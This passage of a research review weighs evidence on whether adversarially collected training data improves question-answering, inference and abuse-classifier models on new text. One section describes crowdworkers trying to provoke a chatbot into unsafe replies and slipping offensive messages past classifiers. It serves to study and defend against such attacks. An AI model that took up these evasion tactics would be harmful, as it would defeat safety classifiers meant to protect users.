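RoBERTa's mean loss on the eleven datasets falls from 7.3 points to 2.6 when the mixed set replaces the fooling set. Adding the fooling set to the original data helps much less, leaving a loss of 6.3 points. Adding the mixed set to the original data reduces the loss to 1.3 points. The resulting model scores lower on NewsQA than the model that got the standard questions instead (41.6 against 44.2), but higher on BioASQ. The gains on the three sets collected by Bartolo and colleagues hardly change in any of these variants.

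Restricting the training data to questions that fooled the model seems to cause most of the loss in performance on ordinary tests. It adds little, because the writers' attempts as a whole already provide nearly all of the benefit. Kaushik and colleagues similarly concluded that trying to fool a model might matter more than succeeding. The result is more striking because the mixed set probably contains so many questions that fooled the model.

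Questions that fooled the model make poorer training data, likely in part because selecting for them raises the share of mistaken answers. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the collected questions. After training on the fooling set, RoBERTa answered only 49.2% of the held-out fooling questions exactly, compared with 70.3% of the held-out mixed questions after training on the mixed set. Some of the fooling questions are no doubt just difficult, but mistakes and ambiguities would also limit accuracy.

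The other likely reason is a narrower range of questions. The researchers counted opening words in development sets of 1,130 questions each, and sorted 100 questions from each set by type:

| | Standard set | Mixed set | Fooling set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions starting with "what" | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Questions starting with "who" | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| Questions starting with "when" | 148 | 103 | 50 |
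| Numerical reasoning, per 100 | 7 | 18 | 11 |

BERT was apparently good at names and dates. Writers who noticed this had a reason to ask about other things, which explains the drift between the standard and the mixed set. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then removed half of the remaining "when" questions, so both factors in the selection formula reduced their number. A model trained on the result gets little practice at finding dates, which ordinary questions often ask for.

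The question types may also explain why RoBERTa gained most on DROP from the mixed set, which had the most numerical questions. In the ELECTRA collection, the three samples had almost the same number of numerical questions (10, 9 and 8 per 100), and the gains on DROP were only 2.8 points with the fooling set and 6.6 with the mixed set. The BERT fooling set led to a loss of 5.5 points on HotpotQA, another dataset whose makers used a model to filter out easy questions, but which isn't centred on arithmetic. This suggests that RoBERTa learned to handle some kinds of numerical question, rather than to resist adversarial questions in general. Samples of 100 are small, though, and the difference between 7 and 11 could easily be chance.

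Trying to fool a model does not make questions much harder. The BERT model used in the loop answered 32.5% of the standard questions exactly and 29.6% of the mixed ones. For ELECTRA, the figures were 44.8% and 40.2%. Even these small gaps may overstate the difference, because the passages were chosen on the basis that an adversarial question about them had fooled the model.

### Three models in the loop

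Bartolo and colleagues collected 36,000 questions, 12,000 each against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, where they scored 65.5, 82.7 and 86.9 on exact match. Writers kept trying until a question fooled the model, and only the successful questions entered the data. They beat BiDAF in 59% of their attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%.

In samples of 100, 57% of SQuAD questions had an answer stated almost word for word in the passage, compared with only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions more often required paraphrase, outside knowledge or combining several facts, so they could teach a model a good deal about reading. They were also hard for people. When other workers answered the test questions written against RoBERTa, 58.7% of their answers matched the original exactly, even though the researchers had already removed questions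 that none of three checkers could answer. The researchers did not check each training question this way.

They then trained each model on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. The control was 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. These are RoBERTa's transfer gains in exact match, again averaged over ten runs:

| Test | Trained on questions against BiDAF | Trained on questions against BERT | Trained on questions against RoBERTa |
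|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written against BiDAF | +10.3 | +7.7 | +3.7 |
| Questions written against BERT | +19.2 | +17.6 | +17.6 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | +18.0 | +17.2 | +19.2 |
| DROP | +19.5 | +17.2 | +16.2 |
| Natural Questions | +4.5 | +1.9 | −0.3 |
| SQuAD | −3.8 | −9.1 | −12.4 |

The BiDAF column best supports the claim of strong generalisation to ordinary questions. There RoBERTa lost 3.8 points on SQuAD and did slightly better on Natural Questions. Bartolo and colleagues stress that results on ordinary questions got steadily worse as the model in the loop got stronger. For BERT, the transfer gain on Natural Questions fell from +1.3 to −3.0 to −7.1. A strong model answers most ordinary questions correctly, so the questions it gets wrong are less like ordinary ones.

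Training on questions collected against a weak model lowered scores on hard questions only slightly. RoBERTa scored 29.0 on the questions written against it after training on those that had beaten BiDAF, and 30.2 after training on those that had beaten RoBERTa itself. On DROP, training on the BiDAF questions gave the better score. Comparisons such as "which of the two is larger" make up 60% of DROP, 11% of the questions written against BiDAF and at most 3% of those written against BERT or RoBERTa, so this advantage again looks like coverage of a particular type of question. Training BiDAF itself on the questions that had beaten it didn't help. It answered only 11.5% of SQuAD questions exactly, against 40.9% with the control, and did no better on the questions written against it.

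Bartolo and colleagues also added the adversarial questions to SQuAD's full training set of about 87,600 questions. Adding the questions written against BERT raised RoBERTa's exact match on the questions written against RoBERTa from 16.1 to 32.9, and its score on SQuAD rose from 73.2 to 73.8. They did not train a control model with 10,000 extra standard questions instead. This matters little here, because increasing the number of SQuAD questions from 10,000 to 87,600 had raised the score on the questions written against RoBERTa by only about 5 points.

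The stable score on SQuAD is less reassuring because SQuAD supplied most of the training data in this experiment, and the only other tests were the adversarial sets. Kaushik and colleagues also found stable scores on their original data when they included it in training. RoBERTa's exact match on that data was 41.4 after training on the fooling set alone and 51.0 after training on the standard set, but 72.6 and 73.0 once the original examples were included. Yet the loss on NewsQA stayed at about 10 points. Adding adversarial questions to an existing dataset protects performance on that dataset, but a developer who tests only on it could miss a loss on text from other sources.

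### Why the conclusions differ

The most similar experiments in the two studies trained RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT. On SQuAD, the model lost 9.1 points in one study and 6.4 in the other, and on DROP it gained 17.2 and 9.7. The results differ in sign only on Natural Questions, where Bartolo and colleagues found a gain of 1.9 points and Kaushik and colleagues found a loss of 6.3. The 1.9-point gain is well within the noise, because the control model's score had a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

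The choice of control explains part of the difference in size. In Bartolo and colleagues' comparison, only the control model was trained on SQuAD, which exaggerates the adversarially trained model's loss there. Training on SQuAD is also probably poor preparation for DROP, since most SQuAD questions need only a literal match with the passage, and this would inflate the gain on DROP.

Some of the results in Kaushik and colleagues' tables depend heavily on the choice of control. The tables include a model trained on 11,300 of the original Natural Questions examples. If that model is the control for RoBERTa, the gain on DROP changes from +9.7 points to −0.6, the loss on NewsQA shrinks from 10.2 points to 2.5, and the loss on SQuAD nearly disappears. The loss on Natural Questions grows to 13.0 points, since this control was trained on examples from that dataset. The gains on similar adversarial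 questions, those collected against BERT and RoBERTa, still exceed 7 points. The fooling set does not beat this control on any of the 12 other datasets either.

The baseline data also differed, which changed what it meant to fool a model. In the earlier study, the models in the loop were trained on SQuAD, whose writers also composed questions with a passage in front of them, so a writer had to find something harder than the usual question. Kaushik and colleagues used models trained only on search queries. BERT failed to give the exact answer to about two thirds of the standard writers' questions on the selected passages, so an ordinary question often fooled it. Some of the fooling questions in their data probably worked because their form was new to the model or because the writer marked the answer differently, not because they require better reading.

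Only the later study assigned writers at random. Bartolo and colleagues screened their writers with a training task, reviewed their work by hand, and told them to ask hard questions and avoid words from the passage. SQuAD's writers had worked years earlier on a different project. The gains may come partly from the people and the instructions, so a developer might get some of the improvement by asking for hard questions with no model in the loop. Bartolo and colleagues also used validation examples from DROP and Natural Questions to tune the models they tested on those datasets, so those two results don't measure transfer to a source the developers had never seen.

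A second randomized comparison makes the evidence less clear. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) mainly studied software that suggests questions to writers, but two of its groups worked without the software, one against a model and one with no model. Each group contributed 2,000 training questions, and three other workers checked every question. The model was a version of ELECTRA already trained on the earlier adversarial questions and on machine-written ones, following the method of *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). Writers who tried to fool it succeeded with only 1.86% of their questions.

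The researchers kept the failed attempts and trained a new ELECTRA model on each set. The adversarially trained model had a higher F1 on questions written against BiDAF (53.0 vs. 43.5), BERT (34.2 vs. 28.3) and RoBERTa (26.9 vs. 21.1). It scored slightly lower on SQuAD (85.0 vs. 85.7) but higher on average across the out-of-domain datasets from the 2019 competition (58.8 vs. 52.0), where Kaushik and colleagues had mostly found losses.

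Because so few attempts succeeded, nearly all of this gain must come from what people write when they try to fool a model. That fits the good results of the mixed set but doesn't explain why the out-of-domain gain is so large. Full checking may have helped by removing mistaken answers. The sets were also very small, and Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues note that earlier work found larger benefits from adversarial examples when there is little data, probably because the examples are more varied. An average gain can also combine a large gain on one dataset, such as DROP, with losses on others. The extra effort was modest, with a median of 61.5 seconds per question against 57.2, although bonuses add to the cost.

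Across the three studies, RoBERTa and ELECTRA usually improved on adversarial questions that other people had written to fool other models. The evidence is mixed for ordinary questions from new sources. A loss is likely when a small set of questions that fooled the model replaces standard ones. The loss is much smaller, or becomes a gain, when the questions that failed to fool the model stay in the data. I give more weight to the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found than to the gain in *Models in the Loop*, because the losses come from more data and can be checked one dataset at a time.

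### One round, and models from 2020

Each of these studies kept the model in the loop fixed. The losses might shrink if the model were retrained over several rounds, a possibility the 20-round study in language inference tested. All three studies also used questions whose answer is a piece of the passage, so they can't show whether a classifier of harmful text would lose accuracy on ordinary messages in the same way.

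The age of the models is a more serious limit. A search found no repetition of the randomized study with large language models. In a related study, *Question*, Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024) compared small models fine-tuned on a later version of SQuAD with large models given only a prompt. The small models did better on the dataset they had been trained on. On five other question-answering datasets, the recent large models caught up, and they did better on three.

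BERT and RoBERTa learned nearly all they knew about question answering from a set of 11,000 questions, so they learned little about anything it left out, such as dates. A large language model can already answer questions about dates, and adversarial examples would add to that skill. The results may be more like those from adding the mixed set to the original data, where gains and losses on ordinary questions were small. But fine-tuning can damage skills a large model already has, as it did with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash in language inference. It is still unknown whether questions written to fool a current model would do more or less damage than ordinary ones.

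## Repeated rounds of collection in language inference

Two projects in language inference retrained the model between rounds of data collection, so that writers would have to keep finding new ways to fool it. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds on about 10,800 passages and collected roughly 15 training examples per passage. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds on ten passages and ended up with about 700 examples for each.

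### Transfer between the rounds of Adversarial NLI

In the first round of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), writers attacked a BERT model trained on two standard datasets, SNLI, whose passages are image captions, and MultiNLI, whose passages come from many kinds of speech and writing. For the second round, the researchers switched to RoBERTa and also trained it on the first-round data and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. For the third, they added the second-round data. The training sets grew from about 17,000 examples in the first round to 45,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third.

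Writers fooled the later models less often, but those models had trained on the same kind of attack, so the drop is no evidence of transfer. It is more informative to ask whether data from one round helps on the next. BERT is the best model for this, because only the first-round writers attacked it. These are its accuracies, where guessing would give 33%:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
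|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| The same, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| The same, plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

Training on round 1 data raised BERT's score by 3.7 points on round 2 and 0.5 points on round 3, but both scores were still no better than guessing. Adding round 2 data raised the round 3 score by another 4.1 points, which only brought it to the level of guessing. BERT made large gains on a later round only after training on data from that round.

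The test sets make this forward transfer look worse than it is, because a round 2 example could enter the test set only if it fooled a RoBERTa model already trained on round 1. This excluded many of the examples that round 1 training helps a model get right. Transfer from later rounds to earlier ones doesn't have this problem. Adding round 3 to the training data raised BERT's score on round 2 by 3.8 points and RoBERTa's by 4.6, but didn't improve BERT's score on round 1. Those gains are modest for 100,000 more examples, and the researchers didn't train a control model on 100,000 more standard examples.

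On the later rounds, a model can also do almost as well without the passage as with it. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on all their data with the passages removed, and it scored 46.3 on round 2 and 42.8 on round 3, compared with 48.9 and 44.4 for the full model. A statement-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI stayed near chance on both rounds, so the first model learned which kinds of statement go with which label from the new training data. Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests are very hard. This is partly due to selection, since the writers in those rounds had attacked RoBERTa. But XLNet, a pretrained model that nobody had attacked, reached only 50.7 and 48.3.

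On round 1, the model scored 24 points higher with the passage than without it (73.8 against 49.7), so it did not learn only the writers' habits. On the later rounds, those habits could account for most of its gain.

### Ordinary text and independent tests

When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the standard training data with ANLI, keeping the total size fixed, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most half a point. Some scores rose and others fell, though they describe the result as an improvement. As in question answering, stable scores on the original datasets are little evidence of how a model will perform on other text.

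RoBERTa scored 86.3 on MultiNLI when trained only on ANLI's 163,000 examples, none of which came from MultiNLI, and 90.8 when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The model evidently learned much of the ordinary task from adversarial examples, and it did not come to treat every example as adversarial. It is unclear whether the adversarial setting explains this result, because the experiment had no standard dataset of the same size from a third source for comparison.

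Nie and colleagues also used the stress tests, which cover antonyms, numerical reasoning, negation and other features. They first tuned each model on a development set from the same test, so the scores don't measure pure transfer. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 and on antonyms from 81.6 to 85.9. Its scores on length and misspellings barely changed. RoBERTa moved only from 61.9 to 62.2 on negation and fell from 67.9 to 67.4 on word overlap, although the paper lists both among the tests that ANLI helps with. These two tests add meaningless phrases, which writers trying to fool a model have little reason to use. Even the numerical gain may not reflect better reasoning, since crude rules can solve most of that test.

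Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, ran a cleaner comparison. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI's 393,000 examples, then replaced a random part of these with ANLI and trained a new copy. They did the same with FEVER and with WANLI, a dataset of their own. To make WANLI, they had the language model GPT-3 imitate MultiNLI examples on which a RoBERTa model had wavered during training, and crowdworkers then labelled the results and sometimes revised them. Nobody tried to fool a model. The table shows how each replacement changed accuracy, in points:

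| Test | ANLI | FEVER | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics (chosen linguistic phenomena) | −0.7 | −1.7 | +2.5 |
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | +1.8 | −1.6 | +5.0 |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | +16.1 | +4.0 | +24.3 |
| Winograd NLI (pronouns) | +4.4 | +1.0 | +5.8 |
| NQ-NLI (search questions turned into statements) | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| BIG-Bench (four small inference tasks) | +7.6 | −6.3 | +11.5 |
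| FEVER | +4.0 | own data | +2.9 |
| ANLI | own data | +3.3 | +4.1 |

ANLI helped on most of these tests and barely hurt performance on the others. The weaker results with FEVER suggest that a second source of text is not enough to explain the gains. ANLI's results are better than those Kaushik and colleagues found for question answering, possibly because of the makeup of the data. ANLI includes attempts that failed to fool the model, so it resembles their mixed set much more than their fooling set. Nie and colleagues found that training on verified fooling examples improved a model far more than training on an equal number of other attempts, but they report this for ANLI's own development sets, which contain only fooling examples.

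Two patterns in the table weaken the case for ANLI. Its largest gains are on QNLI and BIG-Bench, which have only two labels, so a model can improve there just by changing how often it answers "entailment". WANLI also beat ANLI on six of the seven tests that were new to both, with only about 100,000 new examples compared with ANLI's 163,000. Difficult examples seem to transfer at least as well when people did not write them to defeat a model. On ANLI's own test, though, replacing data with ANLI added 22.2 points, while replacing it with WANLI added only 4.1. Much of what a model learns from ANLI seems to apply mainly to ANLI.

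### What the three rounds contain

If retraining pushes writers towards new phenomena, the rounds should differ in content. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, a linguist spent several hundred hours labelling the kinds of reasoning that decide the answer in each of the 3,200 development examples. An example can fall into several categories. A second linguist labelled 200 of the examples and agreed with 92% of the main categories.

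| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (negation, word meaning, comparison, cause and effect) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference (who or what a word refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (implied meaning, word order, wordplay) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

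The paper suggests that numerical examples became rarer because the target models had learned to handle them, but the passages also changed. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, where opening lines are full of dates, while the third mostly used news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides. Only 3.5% of the examples from fiction depend on numbers.

The published percentages are enough to separate these two causes. The development set has 2,200 examples about Wikipedia passages, of which 39.7%, or about 873, depend on numbers. The first two rounds contain 793 of these, which leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%, the same share as in round 1. The new passages explain the whole drop in round 3, and the small drop in round 2 could easily be chance. After two rounds of retraining, examples that fooled the model on Wikipedia text depended on numbers as often as before.

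The same calculation for basic reasoning gives 31%, 41% and 42% on Wikipedia passages. The mix shifted between the first two rounds, but the target model also changed from BERT to RoBERTa. These figures do not clearly show steady progress through the task.

Results on the new genres in round 3 also cannot show how well the model handled new texts. The round 3 RoBERTa model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and between 0.22 and 0.26 on the other genres. A large gap was guaranteed because writers had collected every non-Wikipedia example by fooling the round 3 models, while most of the Wikipedia examples had fooled earlier models.

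### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same ten paragraphs from old books throughout. Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not. One group worked with no model, another against a static RoBERTa model, which was never updated, and the third against a dynamic one, which was retrained after each round. Each crowdworker could join only one group.

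The three groups worked in parallel, at the same times of day. Each wrote 550 statements per round, for a total of 11,000 over 20 rounds. Other workers checked the labels, which left 7,684 statements from the standard group, 7,102 from the static group and 6,911 from the dynamic group. The adversarially trained models therefore had slightly less data than the control.

For the test, three of the paper's authors wrote 680 new statements about the same ten paragraphs, and five other researchers wrote 320, all without a model in the loop. The researchers then had 15 crowdworkers label each statement and removed 21 that too many workers got wrong. People labelled the remaining statements correctly 93.2% of the time.

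Over the first four rounds, the model trained on standard data did best. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on static and dynamic data kept improving. By round 20, the dynamic-data model reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the standard-data model, which implies about 79% accuracy for the standard-data model and a transfer gain of five or six points. The static-data model scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

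Standard data's early lead is the opposite of what *Models in the Loop* found with small sets of questions. A single round may therefore be a poor guide to what many rounds would achieve, at least in language inference. A dynamic example also cost about twice as much as a standard one, but the standard model had stopped improving, so doubling its data would probably not have closed the gap.

The significance tests account for chance in the choice of test statements but not in the choice of writers, because Wallace and colleagues ran each condition only once, with somewhat more than 100 writers. The test statements may also have favoured the adversarial data a little. They were meant to be challenging and were loosely based on the categories that the linguist had used for ANLI, which describe what people write when they are trying to fool a model.

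To test whether the data helped only RoBERTa, Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different pretrained model. It scored 69.1% before training on any of the new statements, and afterwards 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the static data and 85.8% with the dynamic data. The order is the same as for RoBERTa, but the advantage of dynamic over standard data is 2.7 points, about half as large. Some of the original gain was probably specific to the kind of model the writers had attacked. Most of ALBERT's improvement, 14 of nearly 17 points, came from having new statements about these paragraphs, however they were collected.

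### Broader data or harder data

Wallace and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider range of the dynamic data. They compared the three sets after cutting each to 6,911 statements:

| | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
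| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy without the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of high-overlap statements that are entailed | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The last two rows measure two shortcuts, guessing the label from the statement alone and assuming that a statement is true if most of its words appear in the paragraph.

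The evidence that writers facing the dynamic model produced harder examples is fairly good. Their sentence structure became steadily more complex, while it stayed about the same in the other two groups. By round 20, a writer in the standard group was stating that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the paragraph says almost outright. A writer facing the dynamic model claimed that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which a reader can confirm only by noticing that his father was one of ten children.

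The evidence for greater breadth is weaker. Dynamic statements were about 20% longer, so that set has about 20% more text, but only 10% more word pairs and 7 or 8% more different words. Length alone could explain these increases, since longer text contains more of both. The lower similarity score also suggests greater breadth, but the difference is small, and the static data had the highest similarity of all.

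Label balance also accounts for part of the apparent drop in shortcuts. In the standard set, 58.5% of statements were not entailed, compared with 54.6% in the dynamic set, so always answering "not entailed" would score higher on the standard set. The model without the paragraph beat this baseline by about 17 points on standard data and 15 on dynamic data.

None of these measures counts the kinds of reasoning in each set, as the linguist did for ANLI. The dynamic data may well cover more kinds of reasoning, but Wallace and colleagues infer this mainly from the test scores that the wider coverage is supposed to explain.

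### New statements about familiar texts, and new texts

The expert test in this study requires unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, but only about a paragraph the model has already seen. After training on 700 labelled statements about Faraday's childhood, a model may have learned who his relatives were, where they lived and which conclusions follow. Writers who had used up the obvious facts would move on to less obvious ones, which a test written by experts would also cover. The model could therefore do better on such a test without getting better at reading new paragraphs.

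Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on two datasets with other texts. MNLI-mismatched is the part of MultiNLI whose passages come from genres absent from its training set. HANS is a challenge set built from templates to catch models that rely on overlapping words. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives an example of this type, in which the passage is "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and the statement is "The scientist advised the judge". Every word of the statement appears in the passage, but the statement does not follow from it. After 20 rounds, all three models had about the same accuracy on both tests as the model they had started from. Wallace and colleagues give no figures, but neither standard nor adversarial statements about the ten paragraphs seem to have helped much on other texts.

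The starting model had already trained on MultiNLI, so a few thousand more statements were unlikely to add much and the result on MNLI-mismatched is not very informative. HANS left more room for improvement, since RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored only 78% on it in experiments by Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues. HANS also tests whether models predict entailment from word overlap. The dynamic data had weakened that shortcut, because its high-overlap statements were entailed less often. Models that had learned from this data to rely less on shared words should therefore have improved on HANS.

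An overall HANS score can hide changes, however. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base averaged 52.4% on the whole set, with a standard deviation of under two points. On the examples where the words overlap but the statement does not follow, it averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of almost ten points. A model could improve on these examples and get worse on the entailed ones without much change in its overall score.

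Besides using different texts from the ten paragraphs, HANS has single artificial sentences as its passages, and its examples depend on a few points of grammar. A direct test would use statements written in the same way about an eleventh paragraph. Wallace and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could train on nine of the paragraphs and test on the tenth.

Without such a test, their argument for generalizing from ten paragraphs to the whole task is incomplete. They reason that if dynamic collection works better on a small scale, collecting for many more paragraphs should make models similarly robust at inference in general. Covering ANLI's 10,776 passages as thoroughly would take more than seven million checked statements, and a deployed model would still encounter texts outside the collection. The plan works only if models can apply something they learn from one paragraph to another.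 More paragraphs might encourage that, because a model with only a few statements about each has little chance to memorize them.

ANLI comes closest to testing that idea, and it brought gains on several independent test sets. But it ran for only three rounds, WANLI transferred better on most of those sets, and nobody collected a matching standard dataset on the same passages. The 20-round study therefore gives good evidence that repeated adversarial collection helps on new kinds of statement about familiar texts, but almost no evidence that the advantage carries over to new texts.

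### The same tests with newer models

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The largest had 405 billion parameters. The models did poorly when the prompt contained only a question and much better when it also included a few examples. On ANLI's third round, the larger models far outscored a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. People had written that round's examples to fool RoBERTa, so the examples must have been hard for reasons beyond one model's weaknesses.

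MultiNLI has become less useful for measuring small gains. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the answers that the largest model supposedly got wrong and found every one open to interpretation. Disputed labels may limit scores on ANLI too. The people who checked its examples agreed with the writer's label about 84 to 86% of the time, close to the rates for SNLI and MultiNLI.

Researchers still test small models on HANS and ANLI. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, where guessing would score about 50%, and *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses ANLI's second round. Scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find but would probably be well above those of the 2024 models. High scores would not settle whether robustness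 transfers, because they can't be credited to adversarial data when a model was trained on much of the internet. Settling this would require a controlled comparison with a current model, tested on passages absent from both training sets.

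## Hate-speech and offensive-language classifiers on unseen forms of abuse

The inference studies left open whether adversarial training helps with material unlike what people collected. Research on abusive text comes closer to an answer because several projects collected attacks in one form after another: single sentences, replies in a conversation, attempts to provoke a chatbot, and hate expressed with emoji. Each new form can be used to test how well a classifier performs before it is trained on that form. HateCheck provides an independent challenge set for hate speech.

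### Offensive messages in single sentences

Dinan and colleagues started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each of three rounds, they collected 1,000 offensive messages that this classifier labeled safe. From the second round on, the latest retrained version also had to label the messages safe. For the control condition, crowdworkers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model. For every offensive message, both datasets contain nine harmless ones taken from friendly small talk between strangers.

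About 18% of the standard messages contained an obscenity, compared with fewer than 3% of the adversarial messages, whose writers had to get past a classifier. In samples of 100, negation was about twice as common in the adversarial messages (23 against 12), and figurative language was also more common (19 against 11).

After three rounds, the adversarially trained classifier did far better on adversarial messages, but its F1 was about four points below the standard-trained classifier's on both ordinary tests. It scored 83.7 against 88.0 on the standard messages and 78.0 against 82.1 on the Wikipedia comments. The published precision and recall imply these rates:

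| | Standard-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages caught | 29% | 65% |
| Standard offensive messages caught | 85% | 92% |
| Small talk wrongly blocked | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The adversarially trained classifier was stricter, probably partly because of how the researchers set the thresholds. They tuned each classifier for the best F1 on its own kind of data, and subtle attacks are easier to catch with a lower threshold. The standard-trained classifier would also have caught more attacks if it had blocked 3% of small talk, though probably not 36 points more.

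Some of the gain carried over between rounds. The classifier trained only on first-round messages caught 22% of the third-round messages, while one trained on the same number of standard messages caught 7%. But the harmless test messages are all pleasant small talk. None resembles an attack, as a harmless remark with a negation and a figurative insult would, so a classifier could do well by recognising how attackers write.

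### Abuse that depends on the conversation

Dinan and colleagues then showed writers the beginning of a conversation and asked them to write an offensive reply that the classifier would not flag. In one example, a person says they love to read, and the reply is that reading the menu doesn't count.

In the third single-sentence round, the classifier under attack flagged 81% of writers' submissions. Its successor, trained on all three rounds, flagged 22% of the replies in conversations. The original Wikipedia classifier flagged between 5% and 6%, so training on the single-sentence attacks helped, but most of the resistance did not carry over. Dinan and colleagues did not test the standard-trained classifier on these replies, so the transfer gain is unknown.

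Missing context only partly explains what the single-sentence classifier missed. A classifier that reads one sentence can't detect an insult that depends on the sentence before. But after training on the new replies, the best classifier reached an F1 of 59.0 without the conversation, compared with 66.4 with it. Many of the replies must therefore differ from small talk even on their own, either because they are rude or because attackers write in a recognisable way, and the single-sentence classifier had missed these too.

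In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers hold 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and try to provoke it into an unsafe reply. Three other people checked each label. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations.

The researchers then added classifiers to a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. If a classifier flagged the user's message or the bot's planned reply, the bot changed the subject. On held-out attacks, people judged 55.0% of the unprotected bot's replies safe. This rose to 87.2% with a safety classifier trained without any attacks on a bot, and to 94.4% with one trained on the new conversations, which included such attacks.

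The first drop may overstate transfer, because much of it may have come from catching the attackers' own language. More than 42% of the conversations contain at least three offensive messages or probing questions from the human, and a classifier that spots these can change the subject without assessing the bot's reply. Changing the subject often also raises the score. A topic classifier, trained on Reddit discussions to detect subjects such as politics, religion and drugs, increased safe replies from 55.0% to 73.3% by itself. It was trained without examples of attacks, but it intervened about three times as often as the safety classifier, and people found the conversations less engaging.

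Attacks with no offensive words still got through. When a user asked the bot with the attack-trained classifier about its least favourite country, it answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there. A year later, Sun, Xu and colleagues still found that popular chatbots gave replies that were unsafe in context (*On the Safety of Conversational Models*, 2021).

### Four rounds of hate speech

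The strongest apparent case of transfer is in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first trained a RoBERTa classifier on 11 older datasets with about 469,000 entries. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators then wrote about 41,000 entries, and the researchers retrained the classifier between rounds.

The writers relied on their own ideas in the first round, received a list of known ways to mislead a classifier in the second, and took inspiration from real hateful posts in the last two. From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of other entries, edited just enough to reverse the label, for instance by redirecting hostility from an ethnic group to the local council. The writers made these edits without seeing a model's answers, so the edited copies are not adversarial in the usual sense.

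The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries:

| Training data | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus round 1 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training data from the first round, the only one made up entirely of attacks, improved results on the second round but not on the third or fourth. The second round's data raised scores on the third and fourth by about 14 points each. This advantage could come from the list of tricks, the edited copies or both. Since the later test sets also contain edited copies, part of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of editing.

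Vidgen and colleagues took about half of each test set from writers who had not contributed to the training data. They adopted this split after noticing in the second round that scores dropped substantially on unfamiliar writers. Evidently, even trained annotators with detailed guidelines have writing habits that a classifier can learn from the data.

### The HateCheck result

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the independent test, *HateCheck*, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people whose organisations deal with online hate. It has 3,728 short cases, most of them written from templates, in 29 categories. Eighteen categories contain hate, and the other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, such as a reply that quotes a hateful statement to condemn it. Google Jigsaw's commercial Perspective tool did best of the four systems tested, classifying 77% of all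 cases correctly, but it got only 48% of the harmless cases right, and just 4% of those that negate a hateful statement.

Vidgen and colleagues' first classifier scored 60% on HateCheck, below the 69% it would have scored by labelling everything hateful. Their fourth, trained on the first three rounds of data, scored 95%. This gain is larger than any that adversarial data produced on an independent test in question answering or language inference.

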